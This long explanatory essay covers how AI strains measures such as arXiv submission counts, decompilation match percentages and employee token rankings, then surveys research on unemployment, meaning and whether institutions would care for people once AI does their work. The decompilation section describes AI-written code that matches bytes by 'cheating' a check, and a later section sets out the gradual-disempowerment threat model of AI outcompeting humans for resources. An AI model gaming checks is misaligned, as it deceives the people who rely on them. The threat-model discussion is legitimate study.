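For years, arXiv relied on the practical limit to how many papers one person can write, and its volunteer moderators restricted the few people who submitted far more than seemed possible. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained on arXiv's behalf that AI had put this limit in doubt. Monthly submissions about doubled over eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then about doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The submissions of September 2026 also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

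Since 1 October 2026, nobody in any field may submit more than two papers a month to arXiv. Boboris called the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. The Chinese technology reporter 闻乐 (2026) writes that rejected papers also count towards the limit, because moderators have already spent time on them. Submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category had grown more than sixfold in two years, while those in other categories had roughly doubled. Moderators were also seeing more thin papers and more "salami papers", which split one study into several papers.

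The limit again gives researchers a reason to submit fewer papers. A researcher who splits one study into four papers now uses two months' allowance to post them, with none left for other work. However, the limit does not test a paper's quality, and it affects a genuinely prolific scientist as much as someone who floods the site.

In October arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This does not prove that the limit failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. The limit affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers, and 21,076 people submitting two each could have produced October's total. But it has an obvious gap, which the blogger telescoper (2026) spotted the day after it took effect. The rule applies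 to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting.

### Rebuilding old video games

Game studios normally don't release their source code, the readable text their programmers wrote. A program called a compiler turns the source into machine code, the instructions a processor runs, and buyers get only the machine code. In *matching decompilation*, hobbyists study the machine code, guess what the source might have been, compile their guess with the studio's original compiler and settings, and compare the result with the game. A piece is finished when every byte matches.

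Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, lists several reasons people reverse engineer video games. Some players look for glitches that will help them finish a game faster, others want to modify it or run it on a new machine, archivists want to recover lost code, and some people just enjoy the challenge. Reverse engineering a medium-sized game used to take a group of volunteers years.

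From 2024 the website decomp.dev published each project's progress as the percentage of its code that matched. Every fraction of a per cent took hard work, so the percentage also showed how much skill and effort the volunteers had put in.

The work suits AI agents because they can check it themselves. An agent can write some code, compile it, compare the bytes with the original and try again for hours. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* calls having the original to check against "the whole trick", but it also credits better tools and the five or six years that volunteers had already spent on many of the games. In those cases AI mostly did the final part, where projects used to stall. The agents still needed a lot of computing. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes a developer's attempt to rebuild the 2009 game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*,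 in which 83% of the functions now match the original byte for byte.

Even a perfect match is only a proxy for good code. According to a post on Simon Willison's weblog, the code should also have a simple, sensible structure and look like something a programmer of the period would plausibly have written. Earlier AI models often failed to write such code. *'The Community Aspect of Decompilation Has Been Broken'* (Moyse, 2026) quotes the site's creator, Encounter, on "cheating", meaning code that compiles to the right bytes but could not pass for the original developers' work. Encounter thinks newer models write much more natural code and can speed up decompilation considerably with guidance and human review.

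On 15 October 2026 Encounter announced that decomp.dev was closing. Volunteers had always published their unfinished code so that others could help. Now people were copying it, having AI "finish" it and releasing the result as their own project, while contributing little or nothing to the original. Others raced to release barely working PC versions while the volunteers were still decompiling the game. Encounter had designed the site to make progress fun to watch, but told users that it had become "a hollow numbers game", made worse by people who ran AI just to push the percentages up.

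The volunteers also wanted to understand how the games worked, which the percentage did not measure. An AI agent can match every byte of a game without any person learning anything about it. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports Encounter's complaint that many people now releasing AI-made versions have no idea how the code works.

According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, the site has disabled its public index and stopped accepting new projects, but still tracks the existing ones. Encounter, who ran the site, does not regard AI as the main problem and acknowledges that the new attention brought some sincere contributors, so it would be too strong to say that AI destroyed the hobby. Rules might have separated good projects from bad ones, but Encounter worked alone and did not want to define a good decompilation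 and impose that definition on hundreds of projects.

People who only wanted the finished code are better off, since they can have it years sooner, but those who valued working on it together have lost out.

### Ranking employees by how much AI they use

Language models process text in units called *tokens*, each about four characters long on average. AI companies usually charge by the token, so an employer can easily see how many each employee uses. In early 2026 some technology firms began to treat that number as a sign of an employee's productivity, or at least of their willingness to work in a new way. Employees responded by using as many tokens as they could, which people called *tokenmaxxing*.

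The best-known ranking was at Meta. Fortune (2026) reported in April that an employee had built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. It drew on the token use of more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend", so the prize was social standing among colleagues. The Information, which broke the story, called tokenmaxxing a form of conspicuous consumption, as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

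Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 700 million per employee, or several thousand novels' worth of text. The Decoder reports that the top user reached 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average. Some of this was surely real work, because an agent that edits a large program has to read a lot of code. But some employees left agents running for hours just to raise their numbers, according to The Decoder. Lopopolo (2026), in *A 50-year-old economics law*, describes other ways to climb such a ranking, including running agents in circles and generating documents that nobody reads.

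Meta's leaderboard came down soon after the press reported it. Amazon told employees that token use would not affect their performance reviews. According to Fortune, several of them told the *Financial Times* they thought managers were watching the numbers anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. A measure can evidently change people's behaviour if they don't believe their employer's assurance that it doesn't count. By October, the trade publication Human Resources Director was presenting Amazon's ranking as a warning in *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026).

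Cost helped end the fashion. In *'You just hired a million bad employees'*, one executive told Lichtenberg (2026) that their company's monthly spending on tokens had risen from about $20,000 in December to $1 million in July, though the company did not want people to stop. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reported that month that other employers were looking for cuts because costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity.

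Employers had met this kind of gaming before. Some firms track the mouse and keyboard activity of people who work from home, and some employees defeat the software with a *mouse jiggler*, a device or program that keeps the cursor moving while they are away. Running an AI agent for hours to no purpose inflates a token count in the same way. Both measures record activity rather than results, so they are easy to fake and unfair to honest people. The tracking software counts an hour spent thinking as idle time, and a token ranking places an engineer who solves a problem with one short prompt below a colleague who needed fifty.

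The main difference is that an employer with a token ranking has to pay for the tokens employees waste as well as losing work, whereas an employer whose staff use mouse jigglers loses only the work.

Scott Wu, who runs the AI coding company Cognition, thinks firms got "carried away" with token rankings and should judge employees by output instead (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards*). That would be an improvement, but how much of one depends on which output they count. Lopopolo cites a working paper on more than 100,000 programmers, in which coding agents led to 741% more lines of code but only 20% more software releases, so the code per release rose about sevenfold. A firm that switched from counting tokens to counting lines would therefore learn very little. Releases are closer to what customers want, but a programmer could raise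 that number too by splitting one release into three.

### Which cases were gaming and which were substitution?

Tokenmaxxing was a way to game the ranking, and a firm could stop most of it by dropping the ranking. The firm lost little by doing so, because it had never valued token use for its own sake.

The main problem at decomp.dev was substitution. Most of the progress was real, but no check could have made a project's percentage reflect the volunteers' skill again. There was also some gaming, such as the code that matched only by cheating, and a stricter check could have caught more of it.

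Paper counts rise for a mixture of reasons, and the count alone can't show which one applies. Suppose three researchers each go from two papers a year to four. The first has split two studies in half, which is gaming. The second has an AI agent design and write up two extra studies, which is substitution. The third always had enough results for four papers but struggled to write them in English, so the new count describes that person's work better than the old one did. A hiring committee that only counts papers will treat all three alike. If it responds to gaming by distrusting everyone who publishes a lot, it will punish the third researcher too.

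Machines can also take over an activity without spoiling it for people. Computers have long played chess better than any human, yet people still admire strong players, partly because tournaments keep computer help out and everyone knows whose moves they are watching. Decompilation had no such separation, and Encounter found it impossible to keep track of which projects people led and which were mostly AI, so people could no longer get much credit for a high percentage. The volunteers, who had been working for free, lost recognition for a rare skill and some of the company of others who shared it.

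## What do people lose when their paid output is no longer needed?

Unlike the volunteers who rebuilt old video games, workers whose jobs disappear usually lose a wage as well as recognition and company. These losses tend to happen together, so it is hard to tell how much each one hurts, or how far money could repair the harm.

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a structure for their time, regular activity, contact with people outside the family, a share in a common purpose and a recognised place in society. Psychologists call these the *latent* benefits of work, and call pay the *manifest* benefit. Her list grew out of a study of an Austrian factory village in the early 1930s.

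### Marienthal after the factory closed

Marienthal depended on a single factory, and when it shut in the Great Depression, most residents lost their jobs. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel went there with a team of researchers to find out what mass unemployment does to a whole community, and published *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* in 1933. Besides interviewing families, they collected time sheets from residents, compared the library's lending records from before and after the closure, and secretly timed people walking down the main street.

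Library loans fell by about half, even though residents had far more time to read and the library had stopped charging. Men walked more slowly than women and stopped more often, and many could list only a few events in their day. The women's days stayed more structured because they still had households to run.

Other researchers found much the same elsewhere. A 1938 review of over 100 studies from the Depression, described in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025), concluded that unemployment took away people's purpose, confidence and sense of time, and made them apathetic rather than politically radical.

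But people in Marienthal lost their wages and their work at once. Families lived on small benefits that eventually ran out, and hunger can also make people walk slowly and lose interest in books.

### A guaranteed job in the same place

Ninety years later, the Austrian public employment service guaranteed a job to everyone in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, who had been out of work for at least nine months. The programme ran from October 2020 to March 2024. Kasy and Lehner helped to design it so that they could measure its effects. They sorted the first 62 people into pairs similar in age, sex, education, health and work history, and randomly chose which member of each pair would start first. The first group was due to start work in December 2020 and the second in April 2021, after about eight weeks of training. A survey in February 2021 could therefore compare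 the first group with similar people still waiting.

Participants could refuse a job without losing benefits, but nobody who was offered one after the training refused it. Some went to ordinary employers, who received a subsidy. Most joined a new social enterprise, where they renovated furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents and refurbished the local museum. They earned at least the minimum wage for their occupation.

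In the table, every score except income runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score is better.

| Outcome in February 2021 | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 |
| Manifest and latent benefits of work | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Well-being | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Social status | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Income, well-being and recognition all rose, but participants' rating of their own social status did not. One possible reason is that the second group's rating had already risen because they knew they would soon have a job. They rated their status at 0.61, while long-term unemployed people in similar towns without the programme rated theirs at 0.50. But only about a third of the people in those towns answered the survey, so this comparison is less reliable than the randomised one.

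The randomised comparison is small too, with about 20 people in each group answering most questions. Still, the programme had no clear effect on physical health or attitudes to risk, which nobody expected to change within months. This suggests participants were not just giving cheerful answers to please the interviewers. The gains in income and in the benefits of work remained a year later.

Kasy and Lehner put the programme's cost at €1,092 a month per person over the whole period, compared with €850 for ordinary support in the other towns.

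The trial does not show how much of the improvement came from the work itself, because the jobs also raised people's income by 44%. In an earlier experiment, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh paid work and others the same value in cash, and the work improved well-being considerably more than the cash did. Refugees in a camp have very little else to do, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere.

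Employers had not wanted the work of the people in Gramatneusiedl, at least not at the going wage, yet jobs that a public agency created for them made them feel more recognised. Those jobs helped others, for example through museum repairs and company for elderly people, so the trial can't show whether people would gain as much from a job that everyone knew to be pointless.

### Unemployed people who retire

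Researchers can isolate the effect of the social norm to work by studying unemployed people who retire. These people still have no job and about the same income and free time, but others no longer expect them to work.

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, describe the difference with a simple model. Part of a person's satisfaction, I, depends on whether they meet the norm for their social category. People of working age are supposed to have a job, while retired people are not, so

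I(working age, no job) < I(working age, job) = I(retired, no job).

The model predicts that retirement will make unemployed people more satisfied and leave employed people about as satisfied as they were.

Researchers used a German survey that interviewed the same people every year from 1984 to 2009 and asked them to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Among the 696 people who retired after at least two years of unemployment, the average rose from 6.12 to 6.47. Among about 2,100 people who retired from a job, it stayed at about 7.2. Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) quotes a summary of the research that puts the gain for the unemployed at about twice what newlyweds report.

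Individual changes varied widely around the average. About 43% of the unemployed became more satisfied when they retired, but 27% became less satisfied. After allowing for changes in health, income and family life, Hetschko and colleagues found that long-term unemployed men gained 0.41 points more than comparable men who retired from a job. For women with no earlier long spell of unemployment, the difference was only 0.03. A norm that mainly men should earn a living would explain this.

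Retirement closed about a third of the gap in satisfaction between the two groups. The remaining gap may not be a lasting effect of unemployment, since the unemployed also had worse health, less education and lower incomes. The gain may also come only partly from the norm, because a pension is a secure income and retired people can stop worrying about whether they will ever find work. The analysis accounted for whether people had been looking for a job, but not for every kind of worry.

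A related study by Knabe and others asked people how they felt during the day. Long-term unemployed people felt sadder than employed people while doing similar things. But they spent no time at work, which most people enjoy less than leisure, and over the whole day they felt about as good as people with jobs. They were still much less satisfied with their lives. In a country with decent benefits, then, unemployment may harm people's daily mood less than their opinion of how their lives are going. This fits the idea that people adopt society's measure of worth as their own.

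### Does unemployment hurt less where it is common?

If unemployed people suffer because they break a norm of working, they should suffer less where many others are out of work too. The economist Andrew Clark tested this in *Unemployment As A Social Norm* (2001), using seven rounds of a British household survey that included a questionnaire on psychological distress. Unemployed people had higher well-being when unemployment was higher in their region, and when their partner or someone else in the household was out of work. The effect was far stronger for men.

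Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2008), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm in Germany*, repeated the test on German data from 1984 to 2006. Across the German states, they found that the gap in life satisfaction between employed and unemployed men was roughly

gap = 1.92 − 0.03 × unemployment rate.

The gap for men is 1.77 points on the 10-point scale at 5% unemployment and 1.32 at 20%. It narrows partly because men with jobs become less satisfied when unemployment rises around them. For women, the gap widens slightly as unemployment rises.

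In *The externality cost of neighbour's at work*, Howley and Knight (2016) looked at more than 32,000 English neighbourhoods of about 1,500 residents each, because people may compare themselves with their neighbours more than with a whole region. On a 36-point scale of psychological well-being, unemployed people scored 1.9 points lower than people in full-time jobs. The difference was smaller in neighbourhoods where more people were out of work, and among people who felt similar to their neighbours.

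Hajdu and Hajdu (2020) found the opposite in *Does the unemployment rate moderate the well-being disadvantage of the unemployed?*, which used 130,264 interviews from 19 European countries between 2002 and 2017. When unemployment in a region rose, unemployed people became less satisfied relative to people with jobs, probably because they had less chance of finding work.

Their method deals with a weakness in many earlier studies. If regions with high unemployment also happen to treat unemployed people more generously, unemployed people there will be less unhappy, and a researcher could mistake the effect of generous treatment for that of a weaker norm. Hajdu and Hajdu avoided this by letting the effect of unemployment differ from region to region and looking only at what happened as each region's unemployment rate changed.

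They think the unemployment rate is a poor proxy for the norm, because a rise in unemployment also makes jobs scarcer, so they don't conclude that the norm is unimportant. Studies that measure the norm more directly tend to support Clark's idea. For example, Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive used regional votes in Switzerland on cutting unemployment benefits as a sign of how strongly people believed in work. They found that unemployment hurt less where fewer people had voted for the cuts.

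Security may also matter more than having a job. Clark, Knabe and Rätzel's *Boon or bane?* (2010) found that high regional unemployment hurt German men with good job prospects, whether or not they were working. Men with poor prospects suffered less, and some may even have felt better. The study found no clear pattern for women.

### Respect for effort that produces nothing

Under this norm, people seem to get credit for effort as well as results. Jared Celniker and colleagues tested this in eight studies with about 5,500 people, published as *The Moralization of Effort* (2023). Participants judged people who worked harder to be more moral, even when the extra effort produced nothing of value, and preferred them as partners in a later task. Replications in France and South Korea gave similar results.

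In one of their scenarios, software takes over the job of a medical scribe, who writes up doctors' notes, but the employer has to keep paying until the contract ends. The scribe can stay at home or keep doing the work, which no longer adds anything. Participants thought a scribe who kept working was less competent but more moral.

Celniker and colleagues think this makes sense as a rule of thumb, because effort is a signal of character, and someone who works hard without needing to will probably be a reliable partner. If machines made output free, people could therefore still earn respect by working hard at something. But others would have to see the effort, and AI often hides it, as it does when it obscures how much work an applicant put into a cover letter.

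The same attitude could also do harm, because a society that admires effort for its own sake may insist that people do useless tasks to earn its respect or support. The experiments measured people's first impressions of strangers from short descriptions, so they can't show how long such attitudes would last once machines did most of the work.

### Would people miss being needed?

In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson treats income and meaning as separate questions. AI could raise incomes enormously, and richer people are more satisfied with their lives in every country she examined. Each extra dollar adds less satisfaction as income grows, so average satisfaction would rise most if people shared the new wealth widely.

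Meaning does not follow income in the same way. In a survey of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than those in rich ones to say that their lives had an important purpose. The difference disappeared once researchers accounted for religiosity. In Japan, a government survey found that people's sense of purpose was only weakly linked to income and more strongly linked to volunteering and community life. Volunteering may not be the cause, since people who already have a sense of purpose may be more willing to volunteer.

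Stevenson also cites research finding that lower-income workers gained a sense of purpose when they retired. If a job is dull and leaves little time for anything else, no longer needing to do it may be good for the worker, provided the income continues.

Her main precedent for losing needed work is housework. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food removed much of the labour that had filled women's days. At first, standards rose and took up the time saved, and in 1965 American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. Many women came to feel the work no longer had much point. In 1963 Betty Friedan argued that they should look for purpose in education, public life, creative work and paid jobs. By the end of the century, the share of American women in the labour force had risen from under a third to 60%.

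This precedent is only partly reassuring, because many women found a new role in paid work, which would be scarce if machines could do most jobs. The feminist writer Germaine Greer objected at the time to replacing perfect housekeeping with a career as the measure of a woman's worth. Stevenson's proposal is closer to Greer's view, since she wants societies to give more recognition to carers, neighbours, mentors and volunteers.

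In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman asks what would be missing even if everyone had plenty. One candidate is discovery, since nobody can be the first to find something a machine has already found. Lederman decides that being first matters little. If aliens turned out to have discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, Fleming's life would be no worse, because he would still have saved many people.

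Losing the chance to serve others is harder to dismiss. Lederman thinks that meeting other people's needs is good in itself, and that a world where machines met every important need would lose something good. The strictest pessimists think nothing could make up for this loss. Lederman thinks love, friendship, art and understanding could more than make up for it, and finds it narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because it leaves one with nobody to rescue. Most jobs are also much worse than a philosophy professor's, so there is less to regret in losing them.

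Lederman still expects to grieve, and compares the feeling to how old people in an Italian mountain valley feel about the loss of local dialects. They miss the words and the way of life those words described, but don't want to return to a time when they could not be sure of a meal.

Lederman turns to the philosopher Bernard Suits for a new source of purpose. Suits defined games as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles", which covers chess, marathons and even a race to the South Pole. Nobody has to need the result of such projects, so a machine that does them better need not spoil them. But people respond differently. Chess has stayed popular, while the Go champion Lee Sedol retired after losing to a Google program and said that his "entire world was collapsing".

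Lee had built his life on being the best, and Lederman admits to being raised with similar values. People like them have the most to lose from this change. They are also more likely than warehouse workers to publish essays about it, so their fears, though real, are poor evidence of how most people would feel.

### When most people are out of work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from societies where most working-age adults have jobs, and it may not apply to one where most do not. Unemployment rates in the German data went no higher than about 24%. Taken literally, the German equation predicts that the gap between employed and unemployed men would vanish at 64% unemployment, but nobody knows whether the relationship stays linear beyond the range of the data.

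*Well-being and unemployment during the Great Recession* (2020) followed 15,798 people in Britain from 1998 to 2014. In districts with high unemployment, the norm affected well-being before the recession but had no additional effect once the recession came. Being unemployed alongside many others may therefore stop protecting people during a slump, when they would need that protection most.

Marienthal is the closest example of a place where hardly anyone worked, and its residents became apathetic even though their neighbours were also unemployed. But they were also very poor and lived in a country that still expected men to have jobs. A society that no longer expected this and paid everyone a decent income might do much better. Unemployed people would not be competing for a shrinking number of jobs, and nobody would think less of them for not having one.

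Retired people already live roughly this way, and people in the German study who retired from a job were as satisfied afterwards as before. But they had spent decades working, and even the unemployed who took early retirement usually needed at least 15 years of pension contributions. They could tell themselves and others that they had done their share. Someone who never gets a first job could not say that, and would have to find a sense of purpose and a place among other people another way from the start.

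## Would institutions look after people whose work they no longer need?

A society with little paid work could still be a good one if everybody had an income and access to schools and hospitals. Governments and employers now pay for most of these, and they would have to keep paying for people whose work they no longer needed. Whether they would do so depends on why they look after people today.

### How people keep institutions on their side

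*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons institutions serve people. People control them *explicitly* by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people *implicitly*, because they can't run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than explicit control, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

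Pay for work has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody pays them to work. If machines did the work, companies would stop paying most of those wages, and people's explicit controls over companies would weaken too. People with little money can't do much damage by boycotting a company, and a strike has no force if the employer can replace the strikers at once.

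In the mild outcome the paper describes, people live comfortably on shares or government payments but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the severe one, they can't afford basic goods because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

A state needs its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. A government funded by taxes on people's work gains when they are healthy and skilled. Soldiers may refuse an order to attack the population they come from, and judges and officials use discretion when they apply the law. If machine-run companies paid the taxes and machines did the policing and paperwork, a government would lose all these reasons to keep its citizens content. Elections could continue, but votes could lose much of their force because a government that ignored them would have less to fear from mutiny or mass protest.

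Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Ideas that ruin the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities, but machines could keep spreading such ideas.

They conclude that these losses would reinforce one another until people had permanently lost their influence, and that this could plausibly end in human extinction. That is a much stronger claim than the one at issue here, that institutions would do less for people they did not need.

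### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reached a similar view in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They consider what would happen after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do practically any mental work a person can. They argue that states and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten the powerful through votes or revolt. Once AGI can do the work, the first reason disappears, and the powerful "lose their incentives to invest in people".

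As an invented example of how this might affect schools, suppose a state spends $100,000 educating a child and later collects 30% of whatever the education adds to the child's earnings.

| Extra lifetime earnings | Extra tax | State's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $150,000 | +$50,000 |
| $200,000 | $60,000 | −$40,000 |
| $0 | $0 | −$100,000 |

The school stops paying for itself when the extra earnings fall below about $333,000, long before they reach zero. The government might still fund it, but only if voters insisted or officials thought children should be educated anyway. Drago and Laine use this point against the claim that people will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but somebody also needs a reason to pay them.

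In an earlier essay on labour and capital after AGI, Laine gave three reasons why states have come to treat people better over the past few centuries. Moral ideas changed with the Enlightenment, countries became rich enough to help the poor, and states needed educated and fairly free citizens to compete. Laine expected AI to make countries better able to help the poor, to end the need for such citizens, and to affect moral ideas in some complicated way. Laine accepted that governments might use AI's wealth to pay everyone a comfortable income, but mainly worried that people who started without capital could never improve their position or change society.

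In the later, bleaker series, Drago and Laine say flatly that powerful actors don't care about people "out of the goodness of their heart". Much of their argument depends on this assumption, which they assert more than they defend. If moral ideas have much influence of their own, states that no longer needed their citizens might become less generous without abandoning them.

### Care as a by-product

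Kulveit and colleagues call the state's service to its citizens a "byproduct" of its dependence on them. Their argument differs from ordinary Goodhart's law, which describes cases like an employer who wants able staff but trusts polished cover letters and hires the wrong people. A finance ministry that pays for schools to raise tax revenue may have wanted revenue all along, and may measure it accurately.

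The ministry can stop looking after citizens without anyone there misjudging what they are worth, because looking after them used to be a good way to get something else and no longer is. The employer in the budget example likewise spent everything on people until machines became slightly more productive. A more accurate measure of citizens' welfare would not change the ministry's decision, because the ministry was never trying to raise their welfare.

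Citizens who have always taken rising GDP as a sign that their government is serving them might still do so after the two are no longer connected.

### Do states that live on oil neglect their people?

No state yet gets most of its income from AI, so both papers use oil-rich states as a comparison. A *rentier state* gets most of its income from a resource rather than from taxing its people's work. The *resource curse* is the harm that such wealth seems to do to a country's economy or politics.

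Several studies suggest that rentier states invest less in their people. *Natural resources, education, and economic development* (Gylfason, 2001) found that countries with a larger share of their wealth in natural resources spent less of their income on education, had fewer pupils in secondary school and gave girls fewer years of schooling. *Is there a natural resource curse on education spending?* (Cockx and Francken, 2016) studied 140 countries from 1995 to 2009 and also found that those more dependent on resources spent a smaller share of GDP on education. *Natural resource wealth and public social spending*, by the same researchers, found the same pattern for health spending in the Middle East and North Africa, with oil having a particularly strong effect.

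Endrikat (2017) found that resource-dependent autocracies spent less on education, and found slight evidence that they spent more on social protection, such as benefits. This pattern makes sense if a ruler has no use for skilled workers but still wants people to stay quiet. A government that no longer needed anyone's work might likewise pay people an income while letting their schools decline.

Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, point out that most research of this kind compares oil states with other countries that have the same GDP per person. Oil itself raises GDP, so oil states are being compared with countries that became equally rich in other ways, often through skilled work, and those countries tend to have better schools. A few studies that avoid this problem find that natural resources *improve* health and education.

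The second weakness is that cause and effect may be reversed. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes research by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argue that conflict and bad institutions make countries dependent on resources. A country that neglects its schools will develop few other industries, so oil will make up a larger share of its economy even if the country has little oil.

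The evidence on democracy is stronger. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reports a meta-analysis of 29 studies that found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico successfully became democratic. Ross also answers the objection that cause and effect may be reversed. Companies avoid drilling in badly governed countries, so without a curse those countries should produce less oil per person than others. This reply works for the amount of oil a country produces, but not for its dependence on oil, which many of the studies of school spending used as their measure.

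In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over as much as two centuries. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and in many of their tests resources seemed to help democracy. In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and agreed about the period before the 1970s. But they found that after 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person.

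Andersen and Ross think the change came when governments in developing countries took over their oil industries. Until then, foreign companies had kept most of the profits. This supports Drago and Laine's mechanism, because oil started to hold back democracy once the money went directly to the state. But it weakens their comparison between oil and AI, because private companies own most of the leading AI systems, and a government would have to tax them to get the money. Also, the main finding is that oil helps dictatorships survive, which doesn't show that it destroys democracies.

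### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Some rentier states have looked after their people well. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor in the 1970s, each had a single ruler for decades, and each later earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

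Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. Left-wing rebels threatened Oman's rulers in the 1960s and 1970s, and the rulers used oil money to win over the population. In oil-rich countries where a movement had tried to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment rose by about 15 percentage points more over 15 years than in those where none had. Separatist movements had no such effect, probably because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own country. Repression also increased, so rulers had not simply become kinder.

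On this evidence, people can have bargaining power even if the state does not need their work. Drago and Laine doubt this would protect anyone after AGI, because a government with AI surveillance and armed drones could detect or defeat most revolts. They also think a ruler who had bought people off could go back to repression later. Oman is some evidence against the second point. Its left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, but the state still provided generous public services more than forty years later.

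### Norway still needs its workers

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its government taxed oil companies heavily, and in 1990 parliament created a fund to save the revenue for future generations (Fortune, 2025). Drago and Laine put the fund at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. They credit Norway's institutions, noting that the country was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil.

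Good institutions may not always be enough. *Resource curse in oil exporting countries* (2018), an OECD working paper on 24 oil exporters, found no evidence that such institutions reduce the damage oil does to economic growth. But growth is different from how a government treats its citizens, so the finding doesn't rule out Drago and Laine's explanation.

Another reason Norway is a poor test of the argument is that it still depends on its workers. An official Norwegian account in a volume published by Tudor Rose estimated that labour made up about 85% of the country's national wealth, while the fund and the remaining oil and gas made up just under 10%. These figures are old, and the fund has grown since, but the government still wants people to work. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Long-term Perspectives on the Norwegian Economy 2024* (2024) set a goal of raising employment among people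 aged 20 to 64 from 80.5% to 83% by 2035. Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall fairly while it still needs its workers, but not what would happen if it stopped needing them.

### Did armies and factories make rulers respect ordinary people?

Kulveit and colleagues also draw on history, citing Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive to their people because they needed taxes and military service from them. They add that South Korea and Taiwan educated their people under autocratic governments and became democracies within two generations.

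In another essay in the series, Drago and Laine draw on the historian Ian Morris to contrast farming societies, which almost always had strict hierarchies, with industrial states, which needed educated workers, prosperous customers and scientists who were free to think. They also compare bronze with iron in the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so it could equip only a small elite of chariot warriors, who dominated the battlefield. Iron could equip whole armies of ordinary men, and economic inequality fell after it spread.

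But need alone can't explain the pattern. Feudal lords needed peasants for nearly all their food, and slave owners needed the people they enslaved, but neither group generally treated those people with respect. Workers probably gained more when they could also refuse to work, or when their employers needed skill and goodwill that were hard to get by force.

Fear of revolt is a rival explanation for the growth of welfare. Eibl and Hertog cite research showing that threats from the left led European elites to expand welfare before the Second World War and during the Cold War. They also cite Paglayan's work on how governments have used schools to make people obedient, so the spread of schooling is not always a sign of respect. But fear and need are hard to separate, because a labour movement frightens a government partly by threatening to stop work.

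Moral ideas, wealth and the demand for skilled workers all grew over the same centuries. So it is plausible that institutions came to respect people partly because they needed their work, but the history can't show how much of that respect would remain without the need.

### Pensioners, children and disabled people

Rich countries already support millions of people who produce nothing anyone pays for. This is good evidence that institutions can care for people without needing their work, though the support comes from several sources.

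Pensioners rely mainly on law, and they have bargaining power because they vote. Children rely mostly on the affection of their parents, who also vote and work on their behalf. Disabled people rely on law and on other people's sympathy, and it helps that any voter could become disabled.

All three groups live alongside many workers who pay for their support and expect to need it themselves. The Norwegian government's *Long-term Perspectives on the Norwegian Economy*, a summary of a 2013 white paper, warned that public welfare would become unsustainable if the share of people who receive more than they pay in kept rising. Machines might remove that financial limit by producing enough for everyone, but they would also replace the workers whose taxes and votes now protect these groups.

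If most people had no output to withhold, legal rights to support would probably last for some time, because governments find welfare programmes hard to withdraw. Affection within families would last too, but parents with no income or influence could do little for their children. The T4 killings show that law and sympathy can fail to protect people whose work a state doesn't want.

### Taxing machines

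Voters could make up for lost wages by taxing what machines produce. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, points out that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. It also says that a tax on AI agents might do less economic harm than a tax on wages, because people may work less when they are taxed more, while AI agents may not value leisure.

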